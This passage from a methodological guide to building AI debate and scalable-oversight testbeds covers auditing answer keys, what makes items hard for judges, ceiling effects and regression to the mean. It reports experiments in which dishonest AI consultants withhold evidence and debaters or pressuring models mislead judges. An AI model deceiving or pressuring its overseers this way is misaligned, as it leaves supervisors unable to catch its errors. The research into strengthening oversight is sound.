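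- **Errors copied from an older benchmark.** One GSM8K question has Marin and his neighbor Nancy each eat four apples a day for 30 days. The key is 150. The right answer, 240, isn't among the options of the multiple-choice version.
- **Items without a single best answer.** Two options of one MATH item give the same coordinates and differ only by a space in the code.

Wrong answer keys should worry anyone who assembles a testbed from existing datasets, as Kenton and colleagues did. JudgeBench contains a question about the path of a hawk's falling prey. The correct answer is 209.1 meters, but MMLU-Pro introduced a wrong key when it expanded the question to ten options, and JudgeBench copied that key. JudgeBench then paired a response that matched the wrong key with one that gave a different wrong number, so both responses are wrong.

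Builders can also use flagged items to check whether a model judge has memorized the answer key. One reward model, a model trained to score responses, matched the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have seen the benchmark's labels in training, although its answers alone can't prove it.

### How far to trust the 95%

Nobody had checked all 20,986 keys by hand, so most of the reference labels came from a model. GPT-5.4 was given up to three arguments from strong models for the key and up to three for the leading alternative, then judged whether the key was wrong. These labels are not independent of the method, which also relies on strong models' judgments. Leaving GPT-5.4 out of the panel hardly changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out biases that all the models share. Land and Bikel also read every item outside GPQA that scored above 0.05, and found that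 GPT-5.4 sometimes upheld a key when the item was a matter of taste.

All the GPQA Diamond answer keys were assumed to be right, because only specialists could check them. Six of the 165 items got positive scores, so they counted as false alarms. On these items, weak models guessed and strong models converged on the same plausible alternative to the key. That pattern is as consistent with a tempting wrong answer as with a wrong key.

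The method also can't score an item on which every model gives the same answer, because there is no curve to fit. Land and Bikel examined the 27 items that every model except the reward models had missed. They judged 22 to be mislabelled, five to be matters of taste, and none to be merely hard. Such items are therefore worth reading first. A wrong key that every model matches is harder to find, because the models' answers give no sign of the error.

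If a testbed hides a text, the panel should read it, since scores without it may mostly reflect skill at guessing.

### The same search with older statistics

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, look for flawed questions with statistics that test makers have used for decades. They start from the common practice of summing up a model by its average score. If that is legitimate, the questions measure one ability, and three statistics should be positive for every question:

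- the item-total correlation;
- the average tetrachoric correlation with the other questions, which treats each right or wrong answer as a hidden continuous skill falling above or below a threshold;
- item scalability, which compares the question's association with the others to what chance would produce.

Negative or unusually low values mark a question for review. On GSM8K, where earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, all three statistics found flaws faster than two simpler methods. None of the three found every flaw, and they flagged different questions.

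The team then used the tetrachoric correlation to pick 50 questions from each of nine benchmarks, covering mathematics, medicine, general knowledge, Thai exams and AI safety. Reviewers, including two licensed medical professionals and a native Thai speaker, confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the questions picked from a single benchmark. The reviewer for GSM8K found 16 invalid questions that the earlier revision had missed.

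The 84% and the 95% aren't comparable. Truong and colleagues' 84% is their best result among nine benchmarks, and they mostly had specialists decide what counted as a flaw. They also counted grading faults, such as a program that accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", which can't happen when a judge picks one of two options. Land and Bikel's 95% is for the top 1% of a much larger pool. The fairest comparison is between Land and Bikel's own methods. On the same data, a simple correlation between success on an item and success on the others reached 88%. The four-parameter model is better, but a builder who already has item-total correlations from the pilot can get most of the benefit without it.

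Like the simpler pilot statistics, both approaches assume a single ability, so the builder should apply them to one subject at a time. They also need a varied panel of models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organizations.

### When strong models share a mistake

If a flag mostly records that strong models disagree with the key, it is only as reliable as those models, which often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do this more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same distractor 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the keys are correct, replacing each one with the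 majority's choice would have made about 16% of them wrong.

Some of these shared mistakes may come from errors in the answer keys, which such studies assume are correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from different companies gave some of the same confident wrong answers on GPQA, and it lists flawed items and shared misconceptions among the possible reasons. The comparison it describes had only 12 shared wrong answers.

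The objection is especially serious for an oversight testbed, because a supervisor most needs to overrule capable models when they confidently agree on a falsehood. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one set of training questions excluded those that a weak model answered better than a strong one, because this pattern often indicates a wrong but plausible key. That is sensible for training data, where losing a question does little harm. In a testbed, the same filter would delete the cases where trusting the model fails, making deference to the model look safer than it is.

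A flag should decide only which items people read. Land and Bikel describe their flags as a queue for review, not as new labels, and *Jais 3* likewise treats a strong model's failure as a reason to look at an item. Review often shows that the key was right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, checked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly and found two wrong keys. The other questions were hard, or depended on a picture or an earlier question that the models had not seen.

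Adding more models is a poor substitute for human review in this step. On the ImageNet-A sample, a human annotator found about 14 wrong labels, and two recent models used as reviewers together found only one of them.

Reviewing only the flagged items also misses any mistake that the models share with the key, because such an item never gets flagged. Having experts review a random sample of the unflagged items guards against this. Suppose the builder flags 60 of the 1,000 items and draws 100 at random from the other 940. If all 100 keys are correct, the error rate among unflagged items could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence, which would mean about 28 more wrong keys. Lowering that limit to 1% takes a sample of about 300 items with no wrong keys. If the sample turns up several wrong keys, the flags are missing too many errors, and the builder should review the whole bank.

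### Keep, repair or drop

The review works best as a blind test of the answer key. Three experts receive the flagged and the random items in mixed order, along with any text or tools the judges will lack. Each expert answers before seeing the recorded answer or any model's reasoning, then says whether another option is defensible. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a similar division of labor for a language benchmark, in which models chose the labels to review and people decided by a two-of-three rule fixed in advance.

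| What the experts conclude | Decision |
|---|---|
| At least two choose the recorded key, and nobody can defend another option | Keep, however many judges miss it |
| At least two choose the same other option, and nobody can defend the recorded key | Repair by changing the key |
| A small change of wording would leave exactly one right answer | Repair the wording |
| More than one option is defensible, none is right, or the experts still disagree | Drop |

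Zhai and colleagues used a stricter version for repairs. Two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and a third group chose one or combined the two. They made no correction that would have changed what a question was meant to test. They published the unsettled questions separately, with the reason for each doubt and the kind of expert who might resolve it. A builder can publish dropped items in the same way.

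The builder has to pilot a repaired item again. Changing the key of a two-option item turns a proportion correct of 0.20 into 0.80, so an item that seemed very hard usually turns out to be too easy for the testbed. Enough hard items should remain. Guo started with images that most classifiers had failed and kept only those with a single, doubly confirmed label. A new group of models still got only 44% of them right.

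The builder should settle the rule and finish the review before any judge sees a debate. Afterwards, people will most suspect the items where debate seemed to fail, and dropping only those with wrong keys would make debate look better than it is. If someone finds a doubtful key later, the experts should recheck every item in the set, including those the judges got right. Many debate experiments use few enough items to review them all from the start.

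## What makes a question hard for a judge

Once experts have reviewed the answer keys, the items that judges still miss are genuinely hard, but for different reasons. A judge may be unable to work out the answer, check a proposed answer, or decide which of two arguments to believe. Arguments may ease one kind of difficulty and worsen another, so the same protocol can give opposite results on two sets of items even if judges answer the same proportion of each correctly.

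### Solving, checking and weighing

Solving a question means producing the answer from the question alone, checking means deciding whether a proposed answer is correct, and weighing means deciding which side's arguments to believe. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes many attempts, but checking that 89 × 97 works takes one multiplication. When the question is why a character in a novel leaves home, checking an answer may take as much reading as finding one.

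In Elasky and colleagues' study, the debater models solved 60% to 74% of the problems but correctly classified 76% to 91% of proposed solutions as right or wrong. Part of that accuracy requires no skill, because a checker that approved every solution would score about as high as the solve rate. The rest means that the models could catch some of their own mistakes.

A judge can weigh arguments badly even when it is able to check them. As a judge, gpt-oss-20B usually checked a solution itself when it saw only the solution, but rarely did so once a critic had commented on it. Judges' mistakes on the logic puzzles came mostly from adopting the proposer's reading of the puzzle, while those on the programming problems came mostly from taking shortcuts.

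More arguments can also make the same item harder. When Khan and colleagues ran debates for up to six rounds, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy as judge fell markedly after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's stayed high. The questions and options did not change, so the weaker judge must have had trouble with the growing transcript.

In a February 2026 post, *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight*, Elasky and Nakasako tested judges who saw only the debaters' answers, without the arguments. In nearly every condition, these judges were at least as accurate as judges who also read the arguments. Judges did better than when working alone because they had an answer to check.

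A builder can separate the three difficulties by giving different judges different forms of the same question. In this invented example, random guessing would succeed close to 0% of the time at solving and 50% of the time at the other two.

| Item | Solves it with no options | Correctly accepts or rejects one answer | Picks the right side after a debate | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 88% | 90% | Solving |
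| 2 | 20% | 55% | 85% | Checking, which the arguments make easier |
| 3 | 20% | 80% | 60% | Weighing, because the arguments mislead |
| 4 | 20% | 55% | 55% | Checking and weighing |

Item 1 would look hard on a free-response benchmark, but it is nearly useless for testing debate because the judge can recognize the right answer once it is shown. On a two-option item, even an unaided judge sees the right answer, so the usual baseline measures something closer to checking an answer than to solving the problem.

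### Evidence that is hard to quote

Khan and colleagues looked for the causes of every wrong verdict in their main human experiment. Judges made 161 mistakes in 953 judgments, choosing the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. The researchers read the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories, and could assign several causes to one mistake. These are the main ones:

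| Cause | Wrong debate verdicts | Wrong consultancy verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| The correct side chose poor quotations | 67% | 13% |
| The correct side did not answer its opponent's arguments | 26% | – |
| The correct answer is hard to show with quotations | 26% | 5% |
| The judge misread or overlooked key evidence | 25% | 11% |
| The correct answer is only implied | 14% | 4% |
| The judge relied on a wrong intuition | 5% | 3% |
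| The judge could not get key evidence out of the wrong consultant | – | 74% |

Only two of these causes come from the question itself. Its answer may be hard to show with quotations, or the text may only imply it. Suppose a story never says that a captain is lying, but his account of a voyage contradicts the ship's log in two places. The honest debater can't quote any single line that shows the lie, and the judge has to put the two passages together without having read the rest of the story.

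The most common cause is that the debater chose poor quotations. The story often contained a passage that would have settled the question, but the debater didn't use it. A better debater might make such items easy, so difficulty after a debate depends partly on the debating model, and a builder who changes that model has to measure difficulty again.

The same features of a question mattered much less in consultancy, where judges failed mostly because a dishonest consultant withheld the evidence against its answer. A question whose answer is hard to quote may therefore be hard in debate but not unusually hard in consultancy.

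These percentages come from only about 60 wrong debate verdicts, so 26% is roughly 15 of them. The researchers also knew the right answers when they assigned causes. They did not examine correct verdicts in the same way, and many of those may have involved poor quotations too.

Many mistakes were not shared between judges. When Khan and colleagues combined six judgments of the same question, weighted by confidence, accuracy after debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. If most judges get a question right and one gets it wrong, the likely cause is a lapse by that judge or a weak transcript. Questions that a whole group misses are more likely to be hard in themselves.

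### A false belief held beforehand

A question can also be hard because the judge already holds a false belief. To test this, Carro and colleagues wrote a true and a false general belief for each of ten topics, then ten pairs of specific statements that fit those beliefs. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed will probably accept the false statement that US policy in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, when it restricted an existing market.

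The study collected 507 human judgments, one from each person. The p-values below are corrected for multiple comparisons.

| What judges read | Correct before | Correct after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| A debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| A debate, before discussing it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| A debate, before discussing it with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
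| A consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |

The 16-point rise in the first row is significant but less impressive than it looks. Of 92 judges, 38 answered correctly at first and 53 did afterwards. A group that starts below 50% on two-option items would tend to improve just by guessing again, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. The nine-point difference between the final scores after debate and consultancy could also be chance in groups this small. The case for debate is stronger across all the rows, because accuracy rose in all four groups that read a debate and fell slightly in the one that had a consultancy.

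Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit carries over to related subtopics. Their evidence is weak, since the 95% interval for accuracy on the related questions is 49% to 67%, which includes chance.

Discussing the debate afterwards added almost nothing. Combining judges' separate answers in a confidence-weighted vote worked better, raising group accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Individual answers were also more often correct when judges were more confident. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of post-debate judgments were correct, compared with 74% of those with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

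Results for model judges were mixed. With no belief imposed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite significant. When prompts told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate but rose from 11% to 21% after consultancy. With the same kind of instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate.

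Instructing a model to hold a false belief is probably not a good substitute for a real false belief. A model that almost always picks the false statement may only be following its prompt, in which case a good argument would not be expected to change its answer. The human results are therefore better evidence about false beliefs, even though the groups were small.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested people with strong existing views in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. Debates between two copies of GPT-4o raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. After consultancy, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

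The two groups' general views hardly affected how hard the claims were. Mainstream judges were right 64.2% of the time before the debates and skeptics 62.0%, and both groups improved by about seven points afterward. Believing that masks work does not help much in deciding whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Carro and colleagues, by contrast, wrote their items so that a judge's general belief would bear on the specific question. A builder should therefore record each judge's first answer to each item, which is more informative than a survey of opinions.

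First answers also show what a protocol does. The figures below are calculated from Rahman and colleagues' results for mainstream judges.

| | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 43% | 13% |
| Consultancy | 42% | 36% |

Debate corrected no more mistakes than consultancy did. It did better with these judges because they abandoned fewer correct answers. An item that most unaided judges get right can therefore still be hard under a particular protocol, and a builder who keeps only items that judges initially get wrong would miss the cases where a protocol leads judges to give up a right answer.

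### Errors that the helpers share

Outside a testbed, both helpers may be wrong, which also makes a question hard to judge. Most debate testbeds rule this out by design, because one of two options is correct and each has a debater, so somebody always argues for the truth.

Elasky and Nakasako ran a programming experiment in which both answers could be wrong. Two copies of GPT-5-mini each wrote a program and defended it, and the judge, the weaker GPT-5-nano, could approve both programs, one or neither. When both were wrong, the judge's verdicts were 11% accurate after a debate and 62% accurate after two separate consultancies. Across the experiment, the judge approved 90% of wrong programs after debate, 39% after consultancy, and 30% when it saw only the programs. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of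 them must be right.

Faulty tests may explain part of the result. Elasky and Nakasako had found broken tests in 171 of the original benchmark's 1,140 tasks and ambiguous instructions in 208, and they used a repaired version. Two strong models wrote the programs, and both programs passed in 82% of rounds. Any remaining faults would be most common in the few rounds where both seemed to fail. If a faulty test rejected a correct program and a debate convinced the judge that the program was correct, the experiment would count the judge's answer as a mistake.

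In three pairings in their later work with Goyal, debate made judges less likely to approve wrong solutions, so the earlier result doesn't hold for debate in general. But it does describe a situation that two-option items can't test. To include that situation, a builder needs some items on which every helper is wrong and a judge who is allowed to reject all the answers.

### Agreement with an earlier view

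Judges may become attached to an answer they have already seen. In the main experiment of *Confirmation bias*, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They gave a probability for each option, then saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and updated their probabilities. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final answer. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 suggested.

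The two groups' final answers were 73% and 74% correct. GPT-4 alone was right on 75% of the questions, so people could have done as well by accepting all its answers without doing any research.

When GPT-4 was wrong, participants still became more confident in its answer after doing their research. Their confidence rose less than when it was right, so they picked up some signs of error. But many took finding no evidence against the answer as a reason to believe it. The suggested research questions were little help. For the 12 items GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the truth.

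The researchers attribute the rising confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits existing beliefs. But the pages people found may themselves have been misleading, perhaps in the same way that had misled GPT-4. The study's design doesn't rule this out, because everyone saw GPT-4's answer before starting the research. A group that did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer would help separate the two explanations.

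Participants' accuracy depended more on the question than on who was answering. The log-odds of a correct answer had a standard deviation of 0.85 across questions and 0.29 across people. A likely reason is that GPT-4 was right on some questions and wrong on others. If so, whether the helper is wrong may be the most important feature of a question for judges who have already seen the helper's answer.

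The same paper offers a simpler explanation for why people working with a model did well on Bowman and colleagues' exam questions. They may have answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. On their own, participants got 57% of the four-option questions right, which is what we would expect if they knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. The model alone got 66% right. If it was equally accurate on the questions participants didn't know, accepting its answers to those would have raised their score to roughly 80%. They actually scored 75%, so they could have beaten the model without noticing any of its mistakes.

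The transcripts are consistent with this strategy. People who answered correctly sent fewer messages on average (4.5 against 5.6), and accuracy was highest when people did not consult the model at all. The strategy works well when the judge already knows the answer, but it provides no oversight on the questions that need it.

### Predicting which items judges will find hard

To measure how hard each news summary was to judge, Cong and colleagues used its residual difficulty, the average gap between its ratings and their model's predictions. Suppose the model predicts that one rater will give a summary 4.2 on some criterion and another will give it 3.6, but they give it 3 and 5. The predictions are off by 1.2 and 1.4, so the summary's residual difficulty on that criterion is 1.3.

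A case counted as hard for a group of judges if its residual difficulty was above that group's median. Judging whether a summary was faithful to its article was hard for the language models in 74.7% of cases and for people in 50.8%. Judging coherence was hard for the models in 34.8% of cases and for people in 57.3%. This may be because faithfulness requires checking claims against a source, while coherence depends more on an overall impression, for which human raters may have different standards.

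The researchers then tried to predict which cases would be easy for people but hard for models, using features such as length and the number of digits and negations. Given one such case and one other case, their classifier ranked the two correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did best on relevance, at 72%. The classifier is useful for deciding which items to review first, but too weak to replace a pilot.

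Residual difficulty can be large because the case is confusing, because raters disagree about standards, or because the statistical model fits badly. The models in the study had at most 14 billion parameters, so larger models may struggle with different cases.

Another approach is to measure how easily a judge's verdict changes. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, had nine commercial models perform 14 judging tasks, such as deciding whether a reply was safe or whether an AI had written a text. It then challenged their verdicts with expressions of doubt, counterarguments, appeals to expert authority or a made-up consensus of other reviewers. Verdicts changed 25% to 71% of the time under these scripted challenges, and 62% to 91% of the time when another model adapted its arguments over ten turns. Repeating the question, adding irrelevant text to the prompt or reordering the arguments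 changed only 2% to 9% of verdicts. A judge that answers consistently when a question is repeated may therefore still change its verdict when challenged.

Between 56% and 63% of verdict changes under scripted pressure were away from the truth, compared with 70% under adaptive pressure. The study describes this as pressure corrupting verdicts, but these percentages also depend on the judge's starting accuracy. On yes-or-no items, if a judge is right 60% of the time and changes verdicts at random, 60% of the changes will be away from the truth. The scripted results may therefore mean only that the pressure carried no useful information.

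Disagreement among the nine judges before any pressure was the best predictor of an unstable item. Its average correlation with how often verdicts changed was 0.59 in absolute value, compared with 0.42 for a judge's consistency when asked again and 0.37 for its consistency when the arguments were reordered. Measuring disagreement takes little compute, and a builder can do it before running any debates. But it misses items on which all the models make the same mistake, since those show no disagreement.

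The absolute rates are less useful to a builder because the study used deliberately borderline items. On an ordinary sample from one dataset, the rates under scripted pressure were 5 to 13 points lower. The challenges also came from only one side, which makes them more like consultancy than debate.

### Do models and people find the same items hard?

People and models misjudge the same questions to some extent, but not enough for a builder to use one in place of the other. Rahman and colleagues showed GPT-4o the same debates that people had judged, and it agreed with them 67.9% of the time. The people and the model were each right about 70% of the time, so they would have agreed on about 58% of judgments if their mistakes were unrelated. These figures imply that the model was wrong on about 47% of the judgments that people got wrong, compared with 30% if the mistakes were unrelated.

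Giving the model a person's demographic details and beliefs did not make it a better stand-in for that person. Its agreement with people after debates was 66.1%, slightly lower than before, although its accuracy rose to 78.5% when the debaters also knew those details. A model judge can be more accurate than the person it imitates and still fail to predict that person's mistakes.

Models and people also seem to find different debaters persuasive. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, model judges rated Claude 2.1 well above GPT-3.5 as a debater, but human judges were about equally accurate with either debater. An item that is hard for a model because a false argument persuades it may be easy for a person who isn't persuaded.

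*Jagged Judges* had no human comparison. The weak agreement on difficulty that Cong and colleagues found is partly due to noise. They compared the larger models with only three human experts, and three ratings give an imprecise estimate of difficulty, which would lower the correlation even if people and models struggled with the same summaries. But the differences between faithfulness and coherence are averages over 1,600 summaries each, so noise in individual ratings can't easily explain them.

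### What to record for each item

Most of the useful information comes from the pilot or from running the helpers alone. It should go into the item's record before the main experiment, except for the changes in verdict, which come from that experiment.

| Feature | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Kind of difficulty | Accuracy at solving, checking and weighing, from different judges |
| Decisive evidence | Informed readers mark the passages that settle the answer and say whether they state it or only imply it |
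| First answer | Each judge's choice and confidence before receiving help |
| Helpers' answers | Each helper's answer when working alone, with a flag if all are wrong |
| Earlier exposure | Whether the judge saw a helper's answer before giving a first answer |
| Disagreement | How evenly a panel of unaided model judges splits |
| Changes in verdict | Wrong answers corrected and right answers lost, separately for each protocol |
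| Type of judge | Separate results for people and for each model |

If the builder compares enough features of the questions, some will correlate with the results by chance. The builder should choose two or three before the experiment, based on what the testbed is meant to imitate. For a test of document review, the most important feature is probably whether the text states the answer or only implies it. For a test of a supervisor who reads an AI system's conclusion first, it is whether that conclusion was wrong.

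## Leaving room for scores to rise and fall

A protocol can help judges a great deal without raising their scores if the scores have no room to rise. On a two-option item, judges who guess score 50% on average. The practical upper limit is the accuracy of the informed judge, since a protocol can rarely do more than supply everything the judge was missing. A ceiling effect occurs when unaided judges already score so close to that limit that the scores can't show a real improvement. A floor effect occurs when the items are so hard that judges keep guessing even with help, so they score about 50% under good and bad protocols alike.

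Scores can also fall below 50% when a distractor or a dishonest debater misleads judges. A testbed needs room for scores to fall as well as rise, because some protocols make judges less accurate.

*Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026), a study of scoring methods, defines headroom as the highest possible score minus the score of a trivial rule, such as always giving the most common answer. For two-option items with balanced answer positions, headroom is 50 points for any judge. In an oversight testbed, the gap between the unaided and the informed judge's scores is more useful, but the builder has to measure it again for every new judge.

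### Equal help, unequal gains

A protocol that adds 1 logit raises one judge's score from 50% to 73% but another's only from 90% to 96%, so raw gains from different starting points can't be compared.

Losses are also lopsided. Taking away 1 logit lowers the second judge from 90% to 77%. If a protocol adds 1 logit on half the items and takes away 1 logit on the other half, a judge who starts at 50% on every item still averages 50%, but a judge who starts at 90% falls to about 86%. Near the ceiling, a protocol with no average effect in logits looks harmful. This may be one reason the strongest judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiments did worse after debates on tasks with no hidden article.

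These figures ignore guessing. With a guessing level of 50%, the extra logit acts only on the part of the accuracy above that.

| Unaided accuracy | After adding 1 logit, no guessing | After adding 1 logit, guessing level of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 75% | 55% |
| 60% | 80% | 70% |
| 75% | 89% | 87% |
| 90% | 96% | 96% |

With guessing, the gain is small at both ends and largest for a judge who starts at about 69%. The right starting point therefore depends on how much help the builder expects. Access to a hidden text can help a lot. Under the guessing model, going from 52% without the story to 95% with it takes more than 5 logits, so a start near 50% is fine. If the judge can already see everything and the arguments add only a little, items with an unaided accuracy of 60% to 75% are more likely to show the improvement.

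### The share of the gap recovered

Researchers often try to compare results with different starting points by reporting what share of the gap between unaided and informed judges a protocol recovers. In Khan and colleagues' study, debate recovered 62% of the gap for the model judge, calculated from the unrounded debate score of 75.6%.

The measure comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which called it "performance gap recovered". A weak model labelled examples, and a stronger student model trained on those labels. The ceiling was the same student's performance when trained on correct labels. A share of 0 meant the student did no better than its weak supervisor, and 1 meant it did as well as with correct labels. The largest students often recovered more than half of the gap on standard language tasks, but students usually recovered only about 10% on the data used to train ChatGPT's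 reward models.

The share of the gap recovered is accurate only if both reference scores are. With the 89% from QuALITY's makers as the upper reference, debate recovered 97% of the gap for Khan and colleagues' human judges. Khan and colleagues expect the true upper score to be higher because they screened their questions more strictly. If it is 95%, the share drops to 80%. But a single reader may do worse than the majority vote used to get the 89%. If the true score is 85%, the share rises to 112%.

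A narrow gap makes the share recovered unstable. Suppose unaided judges score 90% on 200 items, informed judges 94%, and judges after a debate 92%. Debate has recovered half of the gap. Changing four verdicts, or two points of accuracy, could move the share to 0% or 100%. For Khan and colleagues' model judge, whose gap was 44.5 points, the same change in accuracy would move the share by less than five points.

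The reference scores also contain errors. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) measured its weak model and its ceiling on two versions of a mathematics test. They scored 11.4% and 19.6% on the 500-question version, and 9.3% and 20.1% on the 5,000-question version. The researchers considered the short version good enough, but a student that scored 15% on both would have recovered 44% of the gap between the weak model and the ceiling on the short version and 53% on the long one.

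The share of the gap recovered is meaningless when the gap is close to zero. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, dropped four of its 25 datasets because the weak model, the student and the ceiling model all scored above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The gap can also be negative. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), one weak model scored 0.894 on HellaSwag, while the model meant to set the ceiling scored 0.891. A student that beat both with 0.897 would have a calculated share of −100%, and the study rightly treats the share as invalid in such cases.

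Even with a wide gap, the share does not fully remove the influence of the starting score. Physics teachers found this with normalized gain, a formula of the same form that divides a class's improvement by the most it could have improved. Richard Hake popularized it in 1998, partly because it seemed unrelated to how much students knew at the start. In *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) checked this with 4,551 students in 89 courses and found that normalized gain favors groups with high starting scores. They compared it with Cohen's d, which divides the improvement by the spread of the scores, and the two measures led to different conclusions about learning and equity. They also cite a study in which male students appeared to learn more than female students only when learning was measured by normalized gain.

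The logit example shows the same bias. With a ceiling of 100%, adding 1 logit recovers 46% of the gap for a judge who starts at 50%, and 61% for one who starts at 90%. The second judge's improvement looks too small as a raw gain and too large as a share of the gap. A builder who reports the share should always print the three accuracies used to calculate it, so that readers can work out the change in log-odds.

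### A gain without any help

Piloting many items and keeping the ones that unaided judges get wrong makes room for scores to rise, but scores on those items will then rise even if judges get no help.

In this invented example, a bank has 1,000 items. Half have a true accuracy of 40%, meaning that 40% of all possible unaided judges would get them right, and the other half have a true accuracy of 70%. Five unaided judges try each item, and the builder keeps the items that at most two of them get right, the same rule QuALITY uses for its HARD label. Five new judges then answer the remaining items, also unaided.

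| True accuracy | Items in the bank | Items kept | Pilot score of kept items | Score with new judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 500 | 341 | 28% | 40% |
| 70% | 500 | 82 | 36% | 70% |
| Both | 1,000 | 423 | 29% | 46% |

Accuracy rises by 17 points, although only the judges have changed. About one in five of the kept items was never hard. The others were hard, but their pilot judges were also unlucky on average. If the new judges had first read a useless debate, a builder who compared their score with the pilot score would have credited the debate with all 17 points.

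This is regression to the mean. Items with an extreme score in one measurement tend to have a less extreme score in the next, because part of the first score was luck. When two sets of scores have the same spread, the expected size of the effect depends only on their correlation:

expected distance from the average on retest = correlation × distance from the average in the pilot

In the example, item scores from two panels of five judges would have a correlation of only 0.33. The kept items scored about 26 points below the bank's average of 55% in the pilot, so they should score about 9 points (0.33 × 26) below it on retest, which is roughly what happens. A larger pilot reduces this rise. With 20 judges per item and the same 40% cut-off, the kept items' average score would rise from 33% in the pilot to 40% on retest.

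Psychologists have made the same mistake for decades. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, examined studies that claimed to show unconscious learning or perception. The researchers measured people's performance and awareness, selected the participants, trials or items with awareness scores at or below chance, and treated any remaining success as unconscious. Shanks applied this procedure to 200 simulated people whose performance and awareness were only weakly related. The "unaware" people still performed far above the baseline, averaging 64 compared with 101 for everyone. But many of them had low awareness scores partly because of measurement error, so the group was more aware than its scores suggested.

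An oversight study makes the same mistake if it runs judges on all items, selects the ones they got wrong, and reports how many they got right after a debate. Judges who learned nothing and guessed again would correct half of their errors. Comparing debate with consultancy on the same selected items is safer, because regression to the mean should raise both scores about equally.

Model judges can hide the problem because a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt will repeat its pilot mistakes on a retest, which makes the low baseline look stable. But a debate changes the prompt, and almost any prompt change will flip some borderline answers. Since the builder kept mostly questions the judge got wrong in the pilot, most flips will be to right answers. The unaided baseline should therefore use several differently worded prompts that were not used in the pilot.

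There are a few ways to deal with regression to the mean:

- **Run a fresh unaided group alongside the experiment.** The builder randomly assigns new judges to answer the selected items with or without the protocol. Both groups' scores regress, so the difference between them is the effect of the protocol. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that without an equivalent comparison group, regression is easy to mistake for the effect of a program.
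- **Run a second pilot.** The builder selects items using the first pilot and takes the baseline from the second. Discarding more items after the second pilot would bring the problem back.
- **Select on modelled difficulty.** A statistical model can allow for luck by pulling extreme scores toward the average. In the example above, items that zero, one or two of the five judges got right have expected accuracies of 41%, 43% and 48%, not 0%, 20% and 40%.

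The fresh unaided group is the best of these because it also controls for changes in the judges or the instructions since the pilot. Modelled difficulty improves the choice of items but depends on a correct model of how difficulty varies in the bank. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, a paper on pain trials, also recommends grouping patients by their starting scores before randomly assigning them to treatments. A builder can do the same with items, so that one protocol doesn't get more of those that only looked hard.

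### Judges that are too weak or too strong

The judge's general ability also affects whether a protocol's effect can show. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat it. It rates both sides with Elo scores, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. Elo is another log-odds scale, and 400 points equal 2.3 logits.

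Their model relates skill at a particular game to general ability with a line that is flat at both ends. Below some minimum ability, players are too weak for small improvements to matter, as with toddlers playing chess. Above some maximum, further ability brings no benefit, as with two perfect players of tic-tac-toe, who always draw. Greater ability leads to better play only between these points.

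Engels and colleagues tested for this shape in a counting game. Players take turns adding one to four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Language models wrote programs that competed against each other. The results followed the predicted curve, with some deviations among the weaker models. The curve flattened at the top once models had found the perfect strategy.

The evidence from actual oversight tasks is less direct. Their debate experiments used 20 questions from each of four datasets. Stronger judges did better on TruthfulQA, QuALITY and PrOntoQA, but results on BoolQ were mostly flat as judges or debaters got stronger. Models may be able to answer BoolQ's questions without the article, and the questions are very similar in difficulty, so its judges may have been on one of the plateaus. But with only 20 questions, noise could also have hidden a modest slope.

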